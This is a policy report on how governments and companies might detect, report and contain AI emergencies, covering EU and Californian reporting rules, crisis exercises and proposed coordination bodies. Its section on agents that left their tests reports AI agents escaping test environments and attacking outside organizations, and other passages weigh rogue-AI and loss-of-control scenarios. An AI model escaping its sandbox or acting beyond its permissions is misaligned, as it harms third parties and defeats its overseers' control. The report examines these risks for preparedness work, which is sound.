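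Earlier triggers would catch more incidents but also cause more false alarms, and the stress test does not show how many. A company would need to decide, for instance, whether a chatbot's answer about toxins was expert help or a paraphrase of a textbook. The Future Society proposes using records of real incidents to refine such red lines.

Those records are thin. The OECD's incident monitor relies on news articles and takes one to four days to process an event. In the AI Incident Database, one review found that only 214 of more than 750 incidents had entries under a standard classification of harm. Developers have much better information but, as the team points out, the least incentive to report it, which is a strong argument for making reports compulsory. Even full reporting would miss some influence operations, however. According to Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger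 an international response?*, some left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence services and journalists uncovered them.

### Reporting deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) distinguished this duty from the one in Article 73, which covers AI systems in high-risk uses. A voluntary Code of Practice offers developers a way to comply with Article 55. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, gives the Code's deadlines for an initial report:

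- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights

The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also watch for incidents that others discover, for example in media reports and research papers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). To make companies less reluctant to report, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

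These deadlines suit a regulator investigating a failure better than a government trying to stop one. SB 53 allows even more time for most incidents, 15 days from discovery. By contrast, the EU's cybersecurity directive requires essential services to give an early warning within 24 hours. Near misses can wait longest, because the Code lets a company leave them out of its initial report and add them in a later update or the final report.

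After the faulty update, the two-day reporting deadline might not apply, because the company could reverse the disruption by restoring the old model. If a patient died, the company would have ten days to report. Its report would go to the AI Office, but the governments that needed the warning might be outside the EU. Gomez and colleagues found no arrangement that is mandatory, international and specific to AI.

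Chinese authorities are extending the country's four-phase emergency framework (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI, but *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that they were still developing the mechanisms for prevention and warning.

### The agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at two leading developers escaped their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

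The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which it could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Since 2 August, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents that began in a test. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

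Gomez and colleagues assessed the rules as of April 2026, before these disclosures, so the following application of their flowchart is an illustration, not one of their results.

The first question is easy, because both companies said their models were responsible. The second is harder, because if the assessor defers to exclusions in existing law, as the team did for military systems, the research exemption could end the process here. That would be a bad result, since a system that escapes from a test can do as much damage as one that escapes from a customer.

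The answer to the third question depends on whether the developers had lost control. In the case of the coding agent, the team answered "no" because the developer could still have intervened. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably have shut down their models too. But a company cannot use that ability if it has not noticed an escape, so an assessor might reasonably refuse to call the ability "confirmed". On that stricter reading, the incidents would go straight to escalation.

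An assessor who continued would probably link the two companies' incidents at the fourth question, because different models had behaved alike, as long as they did so within 90 days of each other. The harm would probably fall below level 4 unless the intrusions had caused serious or lasting damage. At the sixth question, confirmed harm in two countries would be enough to escalate. In October, about three months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still asking whether the agents had hit any EU-based organizations.

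Even if all the victims were in one country and the damage was neither spreading nor permanent, the eighth question would produce an alert, because a similar escape by an agent with a more harmful goal could be catastrophic and two developers had already had the same kind of failure. Whether the incidents deserved more than an alert depended on facts about control and location that the companies knew first.

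It is less clear whether the Code or SB 53 required two of the world's leading AI developers to tell a government that they had lost track of agents that then attacked outsiders. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, but it may not cover models that a company is still testing. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so the break-ins alone would not have met that test.

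## Coordinating and containing the response, and what stands in the way

Once governments know that an AI emergency is under way, someone has to stop the system or limit the damage. Private companies control most of the means of doing so, and a government can give orders only to companies under its jurisdiction.

### From the alarm to the off-switch

In the hypothetical faulty update, the health ministry would first need to know whom to call. The WHO and the IAEA keep lists of national contacts for outbreaks and nuclear accidents, but no such list exists for AI. The closest substitute is the round-the-clock network under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. According to *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, an article in the online law journal Just Security, only the convention's members can use the network, and only for certain kinds of police cooperation. National arrangements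 also have gaps. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* notes that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

The ministry would then need facts that only the company has. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise that the research organization RAND used in 2025 to explore this problem. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, acted as senior advisers to the US president. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

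The players' preferred response depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they would treat it as an act of war and try to preempt Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. They could not do both, but a few steps made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. The players also thought that the US government was poor at shutting down connected machines and would need help from the companies that make them, some of them foreign. A two-hour game has no real consequences, so a real cabinet might be slower to ask Beijing for help.

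Several kinds of containment are possible, and different people control each one:

| Measure | Who controls it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an older version or shut the model down | The developer | Does not reach copies outside the company |
| Cut off computing power | The cloud provider or data center owner | The system may also run in other countries |
| Distribute a fix | The developer, or whoever maintains an open-source model | Users may not install it |
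| Block the service in one country | That country's government | The service continues elsewhere |
| Switch to a backup or manual control | The hospital, bank or port | Staff and equipment must be ready beforehand |

The developer, the data center and the patients at risk may be in three different countries. In the invented case, the hospitals' government has the best reason to suspend the model everywhere but can block it only within its own borders. Malaysia and Indonesia faced the same limit when they banned Grok. According to Just Security, xAI, which developed Grok, stopped it from making sexualized deepfakes only in places where they were illegal.

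Chatham House wants developers to build circuit breakers and kill switches into their systems. A circuit breaker interrupts a model when its output meets a set condition, for example when it is about to solve the main technical problem in someone's plan for a biochemical attack. A kill switch shuts down or pauses the whole system. Both would work well on a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

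The options are much worse once a system is spreading on its own. In a paper for RAND, Michael Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. One idea is to release a specialized AI to hunt it down, but that AI might also escape control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., RAND, 2025) warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Companies' safety frameworks also had no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

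Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates catastrophes in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". An emergency body could help only with the first kind. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI would have fewer systems to attack.

### What companies and governments have prepared

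The leading developers have written safety policies that specify when they will hold back a model or add safeguards. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies govern a company's own releases fairly well but neglect what everyone should do if prevention fails. A company's policy may require it to act when a test shows a dangerous capability, but the developer, the cloud provider, the power company and the regulator do not know how the others will respond.

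Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. All of society benefits from a well-rehearsed response, but the burden falls on the companies that have to slow down or keep spare capacity. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modeled on climate negotiations, players who wanted to cooperate still stopped investing in a common defense when they did not know what threshold would trigger the catastrophe. Rivalry has a similar effect on AI companies. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking measures that others can verify.

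Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan describing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. In the invented case, it might discover that the hospitals planned to wait for instructions from the developer, while the developer expected them to switch to a backup on their own.

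Companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised, and good plans could earn them lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Without such penalties, the registry could easily fill with impressive plans that have little effect on what companies do. Mengesha accepts that organizations may file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that the filings may create false confidence.

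The later study by Mengesha and colleagues, published in August 2026, considers what governments themselves must be able to do. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for the worst of them. Britain put pandemic influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020 but did not plan for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. In capability-based planning, which comes from defense, governments instead identify abilities that would be useful in many different crises.

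The team first collected just under thirty scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class, it chose three yes-or-no dimensions and looked for scenarios to fit all eight combinations. For cyber threats, the dimensions were whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the capability was concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The team wanted to avoid the bias of an earlier US exercise, in which 12 of 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism.

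The team then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. A rater answers three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario: whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores each capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

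A government can then apply whatever rule suits its priorities. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability earns a point for each scenario in which it is needed, its effectiveness score is at least 2, and its side-effects score is at most 2. A stricter rule counts only capabilities that score 3 for effectiveness, meaning they change the course of the crisis.

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Team members did the ratings themselves, and no capability received more than two. Mobilizing institutions and joint international action ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. But under the stricter rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed systems qualified in 32 percent, more than any other capability. If better data confirm this, coordination would help in most AI emergencies but decide the outcome of very few, and the same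 would be true of an international body without containment powers.

The team judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power. It was 38 percent for biological threats and 36 percent for cyber threats, where existing agencies could do part of the work.

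In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were both useful and irreplaceable. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". That is probably too strong, because the raters could only answer yes or no when asked whether a capability had a substitute, and a poor substitute may still save lives in a real crisis.

Because coordination ranked so high in the pilot, the team recommends two steps that require few resources: governments should choose a lead institution for each type of crisis now, and check which contacts they already have with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators.

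### Doing without a new institution

Several writers think governments could get most of the benefit from agreements between existing organizations. Jon Truby, of the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, proposes a shared emergency playbook in his *TIME* op-ed *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*. He argues that disaster, health, telecommunications and cybercrime rules already contain the necessary parts.

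The playbook would define an AI emergency broadly enough to include cases where officials only suspect AI involvement, since the first signs may look like an ordinary outage. It would set common triggers and name a global coordinator, and each country would name a contact point reachable at any hour. Countries and companies would exchange essential information within minutes, and officials would have authenticated analogue channels, such as radio, in case people no longer trusted digital messages. The playbook would also list containment measures, such as slowing down high-risk AI services and switching infrastructure to manual control.

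Truby would place the system within the United Nations because an emergency will not stay within alliances and because countries without advanced AI would need technical help. The op-ed rejects a "new global super agency", but a UN coordinator with staff, experts and a reporting system would in effect be a new institution. Truby does not explain who would order a company to slow down its service. A second op-ed, which the Centre for International Law at NUS summarizes in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, extends the plan to a superintelligent system that escapes human control. It calls for a single authorized channel for communicating with that system, so that governments and companies do not each try to negotiate with it.

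The proposal in Just Security relies on existing national and regional AI safety institutes (AISIs). A standing Rapid Response Network would join the institutes of the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, and would also include China. Members would be bound to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses a border. In separate agreements, governments would promise to act on one another's warnings as far as their own laws allow, with a minimum response that every signatory could manage.

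This duty to respond is the best part of the proposal, because the International Health Regulations have no equivalent. The deadline is less convincing, because WannaCry infected computers in 100 countries within a day. A network that took two days to share data would often be recording damage already done.

The AISIs may also be the wrong organizations for the job. Most of their joint work has been on testing models. As NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) notes, their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that does not suggest emergency response. Chatham House therefore proposes changing the institutes' mandates to give them a formal role in crises. Governments would fund that role and place staff close to political leaders. The network could then send out teams of technical experts, as the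 WHO does during outbreaks.

Chatham House also wants governments to draft agreements before a crisis and keep them ready. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. The United States led the drafting of a text years before other governments were ready to accept it. A draft AI agreement would settle its purpose and core duties in advance and leave other parts as modules, so governments could choose the ones that fit the crisis. Kigali shows that an early draft can speed up a treaty, but the amendment regulates chemicals over decades, so a draft would be more useful for building institutions after an AI emergency than for stopping one.

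During an emergency, Chatham House recommends using private channels between leaders, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. In the hypothetical case, the government that suspects an attack could use such a line to quickly ask the company's home state what it knows.

### Speed, capacity and the abuse of power

Maas and Villalobos worried that an international emergency body might respond too late once a dangerous system is in use. A possible reply is that the developer can contain the system instead. In the invented case, the developer could restore the old model within minutes while the international body told hospitals elsewhere to switch to their backups. This works if one company controls the system, but not if an agent copies itself from network to network. The international response may then still come too late, unless governments have agreed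 beforehand who may act without asking. Vermeer considers unilateral action at short notice both risky and probably insufficient.

Even a body that acts quickly would depend on companies for information. Chatham House suggests building emergency channels between companies and governments, and letting companies report anonymized data where competition makes them reluctant to share. Outside experts could also watch for unusual behavior through a model's public interface, as financial regulators watch markets. That would have caught the faulty update, because it changed the answers customers received, but not an escape from a company's internal tests. None of these measures would replace compulsory reporting.

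Most states could not physically contain a serious incident because they do not host the data centers, and most have no experts who could examine a failing model. Chatham House proposes building regional crisis hubs and shared laboratories for countries with less capacity. These countries can also prepare for incidents they cannot control, for example by making sure a hospital can manage without a foreign model for a week. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly for this kind of resilience because damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life.

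A government that can suspend AI services and demand companies' data in an emergency might use those powers to silence critics or favor a domestic firm. Chatham House would let such powers take effect only under conditions fixed in advance, and would subject their use to court oversight and strict transparency rules. Truby similarly wants them to be lawful, proportionate and open to review. These limits work best in countries whose courts can already restrain the government. Concentration of power is one of the four threats that Mengesha and colleagues studied, and if a government were using AI to seize control, stronger emergency powers would help it. A time limit on each measure, like the three-month limit on WHO recommendations, would also be sensible.

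Some people fear that planning for failure will take money and attention away from preventing it. Mengesha agrees that prevention remains the better investment against existential risks, but argues that even 99 percent reliability would not guarantee containment, so additional effort may do more good in preparing a response. This argument is persuasive for failures like the update, where preparation takes few resources and recovery is possible, but much less so for the disasters that Gruetzemacher calls impossible to reverse. A company with an approved response plan may also feel safer releasing a model that it should have held back. Regulators could reduce that risk by refusing to accept a response plan as a reason to relax safety tests.

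### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have little wish to accept outside oversight. Chatham House argues that the United States has no reason to bind its AI companies by treaty, since it could pass its own rules whenever it wanted. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that would give third parties access to confidential model weights and training methods.

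A government can issue an emergency warning that a system has failed, and say which services are at risk, without handing over the model. Mengesha recommends starting with national registries and bilateral agreements, and making their procedures compatible so that they can be linked later. Scenarios would be easy to share because they describe possible threats and contain no secret intelligence.

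At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world "urgently" needed something like the IAEA for AI. By July, when the UN's Global Dialogue met in Geneva, he was calling for a US-led forum, according to NUS, and in September OpenAI called for a US-led coalition. A coalition of allies could share sensitive information sooner than the UN could, and it would include the country where many leading developers are based. But if it left out China, it would lack the partner that players in RAND's exercise most wanted once they knew they were facing a rogue AI.

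China included AI security in its national emergency plan of February 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* finds that the prevention and warning phases of China's emergency framework closely match the safety policies of leading AI companies. Under those policies, companies test for dangerous capabilities and choose safeguards in advance for each level of danger. If Chinese officials adopt the same approach, the two countries could compare danger levels and exchange emergency contacts without giving each other access to their models.
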